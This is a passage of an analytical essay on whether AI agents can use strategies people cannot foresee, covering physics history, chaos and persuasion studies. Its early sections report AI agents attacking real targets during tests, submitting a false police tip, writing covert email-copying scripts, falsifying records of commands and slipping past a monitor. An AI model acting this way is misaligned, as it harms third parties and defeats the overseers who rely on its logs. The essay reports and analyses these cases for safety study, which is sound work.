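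Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the models' hacking abilities as catching top researchers off guard. Their surprise was about what the models can do rather than any particular method, but it still bears on uncontainability because people who misjudge an agent's abilities can't predict its behavior precisely.

Once investigators had seen the attack on the software project, they could measure how likely it was to happen again. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This is a fairly precise prediction about an agent that had surprised everyone a few months earlier. But knowing about the strategy didn't make it easy to prevent. AISI found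 that Mythos 5 often continued even after repeated messages that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

### Why familiar strategies still matter

Uncontainability is a claim about what people can hold in their minds, so only a strategy that was new to experts is direct evidence of it. If experts already knew a strategy, its absence from a list shows that the list was poor. If someone left a connection open by mistake, people might have predicted what the agent did if they had known about the connection.

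A list of possible strategies gives no protection against one it omits, even if many experts could have added it. The people who write the list don't have every expert's knowledge at hand, and they have to guess which of countless familiar actions to include. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 in July to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, the model submitted a false tip. The tip went to spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Filling in a form is a familiar action, but few people would have thought to write a rule against sending the police false information about a murder.

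Safeguards can also have effects that nobody listed. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as saying it suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. If OpenAI is right, training meant to prevent one known strategy encouraged another.

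### Results that people can check

An unforeseen result is less alarming in mathematics because people can check a proof they didn't find themselves. If an AI system writes its proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a computer can check every step.

A proof that passes this check is strong evidence that the theorem written in Lean is true. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean version matches the original problem and that nobody had proved it before. If both hold, the system found an argument that people hadn't found, though they might have found it if they had tried harder, since some open problems have attracted very little work. A count of such proofs would therefore be weak evidence of how many arguments people could not have foreseen.

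Such proofs also differ from the medieval householder's air conditioner because they follow from rules that mathematicians already accept. Someone can therefore be confident that a proof works once a computer has checked it. If the proof is very long, she might not understand why it works and would be relying on the checker, much as people rely on a calculator for a sum they couldn't do in their heads.

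Scientific discoveries can be harder to credit to one source. If researchers share unpublished findings with an AI system, they may already know part of a result that looks unforeseen. Laboratory experiments can test whether the result is right, but showing how much of the idea came from the system would take a record of what the researchers told it and what it added.

### What the record leaves out

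People have mostly learned of these incidents from the companies responsible, which haven't found or reported all of them promptly. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI then began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework, starting with six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later it reported four more, including two it rated "critical" but hadn't discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

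Victims don't necessarily notice incidents either. When Anthropic contacted the three organisations from its July report, it could reach only two, and neither had detected the break-in. Public databases may miss even more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of a news article. An incident that no journalist covers would presumably not appear there.

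METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers faked results, broke out of test environments or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Even a complete count, like the collected anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, would leave out the occasions when agents did what people expected.

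The available rates mean little by themselves. Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of AISI's runs, whereas Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about 1 run in 23,500. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times as high, but AISI had opened the Internet in every run. Anthropic's first search covered runs in which Anthropic only thought Claude could have reached the Internet, and it missed some other runs. Neither rate measures how well people foresaw what the agents did. To measure that, operators would have to write down what they expected before each run and compare it with what happened, but these investigations all began after something had gone wrong.

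Investigators also find mainly what they know to look for. When Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, it first looked for signs of Internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that matched. It found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about. This is reassuring about break-ins over the Internet, but the search wasn't designed to find a harmful strategy that left no such signs. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

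The records of what agents did may be wrong. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made it look as though they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR was reading different records. METR saw only small-scale falsification, but Cotra points out that more extensive falsification might have been harder to detect.

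Strategies that people wouldn't recognise are the hardest to observe. If an agent relied on a causal mechanism unknown to the investigators, they might record its actions as harmless or pointless and never connect them with the result. The incidents so far therefore provide no evidence that AI agents have used such strategies, and only weak evidence that they haven't.

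## The strong version and the record of discovery

Nobody has yet seen an AI agent use a cause-and-effect relationship that people didn't know about, so the case for strong cognitive uncontainability rests mostly on the history of human discovery. Yudkowsky's main example is the air conditioner. A medieval householder wouldn't recognise its blueprint as a way to cool his house.

### Why the blueprint wouldn't persuade anyone

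An air conditioner pumps a fluid called a refrigerant round a sealed loop of pipe:

1. A compressor squeezes the refrigerant vapour, making it hotter than the air outside.
2. The vapour flows through an outdoor coil, gives up heat to the outside air and turns into liquid.
3. The liquid passes through a narrow valve. Its pressure drops, some of it boils, and it becomes colder than the room.
4. The cold liquid flows through an indoor coil, takes in heat from the room and boils away. The vapour then returns to the compressor.

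To see why this cools a house, a tenth-century householder would need to know several facts:

- Squeezing a gas heats it. nikko, in *I love my fridge*, gives the example of the fire piston, an old survival tool that heats kindling by compressing air rapidly.
- A liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, so the same fluid can boil in the cold coil and condense in the hot one.
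- A liquid takes in heat when it boils and gives it back when it condenses.
- Some substances boil well below room temperature.
- An electric current can turn a motor, which can drive the compressor.

He might know a little of this already. From around 400 BC, the Persians had icehouses that worked by evaporation, according to Big Think. He could also do without electricity, since a waterwheel can turn a compressor. As *A fridge, nothing special, right?* (2015) recounts, the physician John Gorrie built a machine in 1844 to cool the air for his yellow fever patients, decades before houses had electric power. People in the tenth century mainly lacked knowledge of how pressure, temperature and boiling are connected.

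To a reader who didn't know about that connection, even an exact blueprint would look like a bad idea. The fluid returns to where it started, and nobody adds any ice. The pump gets warm, and one of the coils gives off heat. A sensible reader would expect the machine to do nothing or to warm the house. He also couldn't pick the right blueprint from similar ones, because he wouldn't know that the same design would fail with water in the pipes.

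But he could build the air conditioner and feel the cold air with his hand. Strong uncontainability is about what people expect before they try something, and a trial can show them that a design works even if they don't know the theory behind it. Testing is fine for an air conditioner, but it doesn't help if the first trial does irreversible harm.

### Three grades of incomprehension

The air conditioner is an example of a strategy that people could not recognise in advance. This is different from a strategy they merely could not invent, and from one they could not understand even after an explanation.

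AlphaZero's queen sacrifice may be a strategy that people could not have invented, or at least had not invented. The grandmasters could follow it once they saw it, because they knew all the rules that made it work. Someone who fails to invent a strategy can still judge it well, so a person reviewing an AI's plans could reject the dangerous ones.

A reviewer who can't recognise what a plan would do is in a much worse position, because a harmful plan may look pointless. Explanation still works, though. A patient teacher with a pump and a few demonstrations could probably convince the tenth-century householder within days. But the reviewer may have to get the explanation from the agent whose plan she is reviewing.

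Yudkowsky compares strategies that people couldn't understand even after an explanation to an air conditioner encountered by a chimpanzee. He sets aside as trivial the fact that a person with enough paper could carry out every step of a smarter mind's reasoning, since someone can follow the steps without understanding what they mean. He leaves open whether any useful domain is beyond human understanding in this sense.

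History can't settle that question, because it contains only discoveries that people came to understand. Noahpinion's *The Third Magic* describes history and science as humanity's two great ways of gaining power over the world, and speculates that AI could be a third. It also raises a milder worry, that people may lose the habit of understanding the technology they use. But people's failure to understand a machine is weak evidence that nobody could, and the strong version doesn't depend on this kind of incomprehension.

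### Induction from earlier centuries

One argument for the strong version is that people only partly understand some domains. Yudkowsky's example is human psychology. It is complicated and has many unknown pathways, and earlier discoveries of ways to exploit people were often surprising. In December 1997, for instance, flashing lights in a television cartoon sent more than 600 Japanese viewers to hospital. Doctors already knew that flashing lights could cause seizures, but the broadcaster hadn't considered the risk. The case still shows that a screen can affect people in ways unrelated to the information it conveys.

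The other argument is inductive. People in the tenth century could not have listed in advance what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both were equally human. Every earlier generation was unaware of some important causes, so ours probably is too.

The example is awkward for a claim about intelligence, because people in the twentieth century had inherited a thousand more years of observations than people in the tenth but weren't cleverer. Science Friday's *Stepping Inside The Global Cold Chain* dates the ability to produce cold at will to little more than 150 years ago. The induction shows that people with more knowledge can use strategies that others wouldn't recognise. Applying it to a smarter agent requires explaining how the agent would get that knowledge.

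We can test whether people know where their knowledge ends by looking at the record of expert opinion. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to say so, because physicists were firing protons at nuclei, and so few hit that the beam used far more energy than the collisions released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits a nucleus releases more neutrons. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

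Rutherford was right about protons, but he mistook the failure of the methods he knew for a limit on all methods. The philosopher Auguste Comte and the physicist Lord Kelvin made similar mistakes. Some other supposed limits have held.

| Claimed limit | Basis for the claim | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can learn the chemical composition of the stars (Comte, 1835) | No way to get a sample | Failed: from 1859, physicists identified elements from lines in the spectrum of sunlight |
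| The Sun has almost certainly not shone for 500 million years (Kelvin, 1862) | The sources of heat known at the time | Failed: the Sun runs on nuclear fusion and is about 4.6 billion years old |
| Atoms won't be a useful source of power (Rutherford, 1933) | The ways of splitting atoms known at the time | Failed: nuclear reactors work |
| No machine can create energy | A law that covers every known process | Held |
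| No signal can travel faster than light | Relativity and its many tests | Held |

The claims that failed were surveys of known methods, while those that held describe something all methods have in common. The comparison is a little unfair, because I chose laws that physicists still accept, and other general laws have failed. Until 1956, physicists assumed that any physical process and its mirror image follow the same laws. Chien-Shiung Wu's experiment on the beta decay of radioactive cobalt then showed that this is false. The assumption had passed many tests, but nobody had tested it properly on beta decay.

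Even conservation of energy once looked doubtful, because energy seemed to disappear in some radioactive decays. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the law, but in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle was carrying the energy away, and physicists detected it in 1956. Astronomers had also proposed an unseen object when Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, describes how they were so confident in Newton that they blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. The planet didn't exist, and Newton's theory was wrong. It would have been hard to tell beforehand which explanation would succeed.

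A limit can also be genuine but further away than people think. nikko notes that a refrigerator can move about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity it uses. This may look like a violation of conservation of energy, but the machine only moves heat and doesn't create it. The theoretical maximum is

*T*cold / (*T*hot − *T*cold),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a room at 24°C and outside air at 40°C, that comes to 297/16, or over 18 watts of heat per watt of power. So physics does set a firm limit, but it leaves plenty of room for machines better than today's.

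Knowing the basic laws doesn't mean knowing all the mechanisms they allow. A physicist in 1935 already had the quantum theory needed to follow an explanation of the transistor. An mRNA vaccine needs no new law of physics, but a biologist that year could not have made sense of its full sequence, because nobody yet knew how cells store and read genetic information. The induction is therefore more convincing for biology and psychology than for the physics of everyday objects.

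### What known physics and the empty sky rule out

The best argument against the strong version is that people understand some domains very well. Yudkowsky's example is that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so the agent would have to remove three. Chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons outside the nucleus, and their energies are a few electronvolts per atom. Removing a proton takes millions of electronvolts, which no mixture of reagents can supply.

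The limit holds only when stated carefully. An eighteenth-century chemist who said that nobody could ever turn lead into gold by any means would have been wrong, because particle accelerators can do it in minute amounts. The limit also rules out only one method of getting gold, so an agent that wanted gold could still buy or steal it.

Yudkowsky's other argument against the strong version uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe is huge and old but we see no sign of anyone else. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places no one had visited before, we might expect visitors from very far away, so their absence is evidence against such physics.

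It is weak evidence. Let *p* be the chance that, if such travel were possible, somebody would have used it to reach us in a way we could see. If nobody would have reached us without it, seeing no visitors multiplies the odds that such travel is possible by 1 − *p*. If *p* is 90%, the odds fall tenfold, but if intelligent life is so rare that *p* is 1%, they fall by only 1%. The paradox is also evidence only about abilities that would be visible across space, which excludes unknown ways of influencing a person or damaging a computer.

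### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, returned to the subject in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", argues that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. According to the online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter answers the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics, so the technology Yudkowsky and Soares imagine is impossible.

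Their supplement on *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* answers a version of this objection with an example from nature. Algae are microscopic factories that run on sunlight and copy themselves, though such machines may sound fantastic. The example proves that physics allows them, which a general appeal to unknown science could not do. It doesn't show how quickly anyone could design a new one, since evolution had billions of years of trials. It also relies on a cause that people already know, so it supports the ordinary form of uncontainability better than the strong one.

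Some of the book's critics were not convinced by its examples. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, calls the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and complains of "premises that aren't fully explained". A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, commenting on another critical review, objected more specifically that Yudkowsky overstates what intelligence can achieve alone. The reader's main example was a claim about a falling apple that Yudkowsky made 17 years before the book.

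### "That Alien Message"

The claim comes from Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008), which is about how much a smart enough mind could learn from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, spelling out a message of 4,194,304 bits over about seven weeks. After ten years of study, people's two main theories are that the message shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it shows a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. A second message fits the five-dimensional theory and not the automaton. Over the following decades, people work out most of the physics of the senders' universe.

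The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and humanity is in the position of an AI in a box. People get onto the aliens' Internet, work out how the alien equivalent of proteins folds, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials, which produces tiny machines. This takes three of the aliens' days, which is half a billion years for the humans.

General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

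The argument depends on counting bits. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the probability of the remaining hypotheses. At that maximum rate, 20 bits could pick one hypothesis out of about a million equally likely ones. A small uncompressed webcam picture, 640 pixels by 480, has over seven million bits, which is more than the first message in the story. One reader estimated that the basic equations of modern physics would fit into less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits).

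The ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could represent and gives simpler ones more weight. No real machine can do this exactly, but he uses it to show that the theoretical limit is far above human performance.

The calculation gives only a maximum. How much a frame says about two theories, *A* and *B*, depends on how differently they predict it:

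log₂(odds after) = log₂(odds before) + log₂[*P*(frame | *A*) / *P*(frame | *B*)].

If both theories predict the pixels equally well, the last term is zero, however many pixels there are. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The dispute is therefore about whether the frames contain any bits that depend on the true theory of gravity.

### What three frames can show

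titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish at odds and who is also a computational physicist, examined this in detail. titotal accepts that a few frames would tell a superintelligence a great deal. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple could reveal that it is a solid object in three dimensions, because points near its centre move further across the picture than those near its edge. A third frame could suggest that it is accelerating. But later frames mostly repeat the same information, and the twenty-first adds very little to the first twenty.

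Gravity between the apples themselves is far too weak to see. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives a force between them of

*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

If only the other apple's gravity acted on it, each apple would move just over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass, but this doesn't change the conclusion.) If each pixel covers half a millimetre, the apple moves less than three millionths of a pixel. A gentle breeze would push on it several billion times as hard as the other apple does. Two apples falling side by side would therefore look like evidence that objects do not attract each other.

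The apple's fall has many possible explanations. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires a body outside the picture about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. To confirm that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the agent would have to notice that the apple's acceleration changes by about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre. Near the Earth's surface, the difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions is even smaller, roughly one part in a billion. The blade of grass doesn't help much, because how far it bends depends on its weight and stiffness, which the agent doesn't know.

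Physicists told these theories apart with instruments built for the purpose. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory with heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind. The evidence for general relativity included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the bending of starlight during an eclipse. titotal's essay also asks readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics whose programs contained no theory of gravity.

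Readers on LessWrong had several replies:

- Newton's theory seems simpler to people because they find flat space natural. To a mind that knew curved geometry just as well, general relativity might be about as simple, so both theories would stay on the list.
- A real photograph contains other clues, such as the colours of light, which might lead to electromagnetism and from there to relativity. titotal answered that a camera records only three broad bands of colour, which is too few to reconstruct a spectrum.
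- Apples and grass need chemistry, so an agent could ask which laws of physics allow living things to exist. titotal answered that the simulated apple needed no chemistry.

Another reader pointed out that a complete hypothesis has to explain the picture as well as the laws, so it must include a camera, a planet and apples. Describing these takes far more bits than the equations, so a reasoner that favours simple hypotheses overall might prefer a more complicated law with a simpler account of where the picture came from.

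The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. titotal interprets Yudkowsky as saying that the agent would give general relativity a decently high probability, but Yudkowsky said only that the agent would be considering it. The weaker claim could easily be true, because an agent that listed all the simple theories of physics would have general relativity on its list before it saw any frames. But to use an unknown cause deliberately, the agent has to find out which theory on the list is true, and titotal makes a good case that it couldn't do that from three frames.

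This doesn't show that an AI couldn't learn about unknown causes in other ways. titotal says that no real AI would be as constrained as one with two or three frames, and that an AI with the same information as human physicists could deduce the laws far faster than they did. In the story, too, people read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their supplement that an AI would have to spend some time on physical tests, but think this probably wouldn't hinder a superintelligence much. Both sides therefore agree that experiments are necessary, but disagree about how many an agent would need and how long they would take.

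An agent might also exploit a cause without knowing what it is, as Thompson's evolutionary algorithm did with his chip, but that took about 250,000 trials.

### Could an AI rediscover relativity?

The history of general relativity gives some support to each side. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, emphasises that Einstein had little data to prompt the theory, since Newton's was extremely accurate and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. Zahavy therefore argues that Einstein can't have found the theory by looking for patterns in data. He thinks it took a creative leap to new axioms, and he believes large language models are structurally incapable of making such a leap. But he thinks a modern model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest.

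If he is right about Einstein, a shortage of surprising data doesn't prevent a great discovery, which supports Yudkowsky's case. But Einstein had much more than three frames, including Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and measurements showing that objects of different mass fall equally fast to within about one part in a billion. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the correct equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. That mistake set Einstein back two years, so a more careful thinker could have finished sooner with the same evidence.

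The Einstein test is a recent proposal to find out whether an AI could do the same. A committee chooses a historical breakthrough and gives the AI only what people knew before it. The AI may ask for experiments, and human assistants supply the results if the experiments were possible at the time. The AI passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

The hardest part is keeping later knowledge out. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern language model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events, so researchers have to train a new model on old text. Later knowledge can still leak in, because modern systems for reading scanned pages sometimes insert present-day facts.

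*GPT-1905* is one model of this kind. It has 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, and was trained on about 40 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from English books and newspapers published before 1905. Those texts cover Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. *Introducing talkie* presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text. It can't be used for this test because its texts run to the end of 1930, long after Einstein published both theories.

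A failure by *GPT-1905* would be weak evidence that future AIs would fail, because it is small and was trained on little text by modern standards. A success at special relativity would be hard to interpret too. Lorentz had published the central equations by 1904, so the model might only need to reinterpret what was in its training data. General relativity would be a better test, because much less of it existed beforehand.

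Another approach is to invent the physics, so that no model can have read about it. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes an attempt to find out whether AI systems can infer new rules. In ARIA's Albert Benchmark, agents investigate simulated worlds whose rules are hidden from them. ARIA runs each model three times in each world and counts only the best run, so the scores measure what a model can do on a good attempt, not what it usually does. These tests can show whether an agent is able to discover causes it doesn't know, but not whether it would find causes that nobody knows, because people wrote the rules.

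In early runs, some agents found old logs and tried to read about previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. This spoiled the test, but it would be a sensible way to learn in the real world, where an agent could start with everything people have published and save its experiments for what they haven't found out.

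## Measured limits on what intelligence can achieve

Even an agent that knew every law of physics could not predict some things, which limits how well anyone can do tasks that depend on predicting them. If people are already close to such limits in many domains, the premise that almost all real-world domains are rich could fail. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly because the game is easy. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked instead for tasks so hard that no intelligence could do them well.

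### Twelve bounces

Heninger's example is a simplified pinball machine. Three round disks of radius *R* = 2 cm sit near the top, arranged in a triangle with gaps of *L* = 5 cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls heading for the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart:

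1. They hit the curved edge at slightly different places. Measured from the centre of the disk, the angle between those places is at least *d*/*R*.
2. Bouncing doubles the difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*dL*/*R* apart.

With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of one might miss it completely.

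Better equipment hardly extends how far ahead a player can predict the ball's path. If she can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, she can predict its path for about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine bounces.

Heninger says nobody could place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a speed. This overstates the quantum limit for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation puts the limit at around 20 bounces instead of 12. But the correction also shows how strong his argument is, because an error of a factor of millions in the achievable precision changes the limit by only about eight bounces.

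Physicists call a system chaotic when small errors grow exponentially. Weather is the classic example. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of useful weather forecasts at about ten days, after which historical averages do better than a detailed simulation.

### Chaos in the brain

The same analysis applies the idea to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and when they do, errors typically grow on a timescale of less than a second, so even the most accurate copy of someone's brain that physics allows would soon stop matching the original. If so, an AI couldn't find the perfect thing to say to someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of that person. It also couldn't carry out a plan where its remark slightly changes a listener's tone of voice and starts a chain of events that ends with somebody building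 a dangerous factory, because something chaotic would break the chain.

AI Impacts concludes that some aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for any intelligence, but doesn't claim to have proved it. It also notes that brains aren't chaotic in every respect, and that even chaotic behaviour can have predictable averages. For example, it's easy to predict that a woman will answer in the language in which you spoke to her, even though nobody can predict exactly how long she'll pause before her next word. Con artists rely on regularities like the language she'll answer in, so they don't need to simulate anyone's brain.

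AI Impacts also rejects a more ambitious argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb, so people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence at running a company. Their evidence included Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. But chief executives may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and employers who select for those will hire less intelligent executives on average. AI Impacts thinks the argument shows that a superintelligence's advantage might be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

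### Planning around what nobody can predict

The obvious reply is that a good planner avoids plans that depend on unpredictable events. Pinball players already do this. As Heninger explains, professionals catch the ball on a flipper and then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They spend as little time as possible in the part of the board where his calculation applies. (Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and he guesses that the designers were trying to put the chaos back.)

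A planner can also use feedback, as a thermostat does when it keeps a house warm through winter weather that nobody could forecast. Control is sometimes possible even without feedback. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) swings chaotically if left alone, but vibrating its pivot fast enough can hold it upright.

Powerful plans can succeed in a chaotic world, as people showed by landing on the Moon and wiping out smallpox. An agent in a conflict only has to do better than its opponents, who can't predict the chaotic parts either. So chaos would protect people from a smarter planner only if they had already found most of the regularities it could use.

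The reply assumes that the agent can keep observing and adjusting whatever it is steering. If it can act only once, or learns the results too late, its errors grow uncorrected. Other people can also act against it. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could set off a long chain of planned events with one clever sentence, but a much weaker reason to doubt what an agent could do if it could keep watching and acting.

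Kaj Sotala reached a similar view in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He accepts that prediction has limits but thinks they are well above human ability. His main evidence is the "superforecasters", the people who did best in a large forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away, and most had no special expertise in the subjects. Sotala also cites research suggesting that people can keep only about three causal factors in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop. A machine with more working memory could track many more.

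This evidence supports him only partly. The gap between superforecasters and everybody else shows that most people are well below the limit of forecasting accuracy, but superforecasters might already be close to it. Sotala also quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who thought that long-term political forecasting was impossible. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But a domain that looks unpredictable may become predictable to someone with better tools, and Sotala points out that weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork.

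### The claim that people are already near the ceiling

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that trained people perform nearly as well as possible at some of the tasks that worry people most. They argue this in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their broader thesis is that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can remain in control of it.

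They expect AI to leave people far behind, as it has in chess, in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they think, there is a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They give two examples:

- AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They expect this to hold "particularly" for teams of people, and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools".
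- They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The wording about self-interest is important to the paper's predictions. The paper criticises an earlier test in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. It also acknowledges that its predictions aren't precise. People are known to have minor weaknesses, such as limited patience, and it isn't clear whether an AI that won only because it was more patient would count against the predictions.

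They accept that people are slow, but think this is irrelevant in most areas because few tasks need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. This assumption matters a great deal for persuasion.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

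The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations. The table shows how many points each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

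| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours training with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed somebody's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their results improved by one point, which could easily be chance.

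The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of its messages. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write at about the debaters' length and speed, the difference in persuasion was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

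This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view in one way, because skilled people did as well as the AI at the same speed. But an AI doesn't have to write at human speed, and most of its advantage in these conversations came from speed. The experiments also barred people from pasting in text, which kept them from using AI but may have slowed them down. A debater with a file of prepared facts might have done better, and Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly interested in people who have tools.

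In the fourth experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised an average of 21.3 pence more per person, and 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised 6.6 pence more. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did (11.3 to 18.1).

The persuasive effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the first three experiments for their opinions again, a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which may be no effect at all. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

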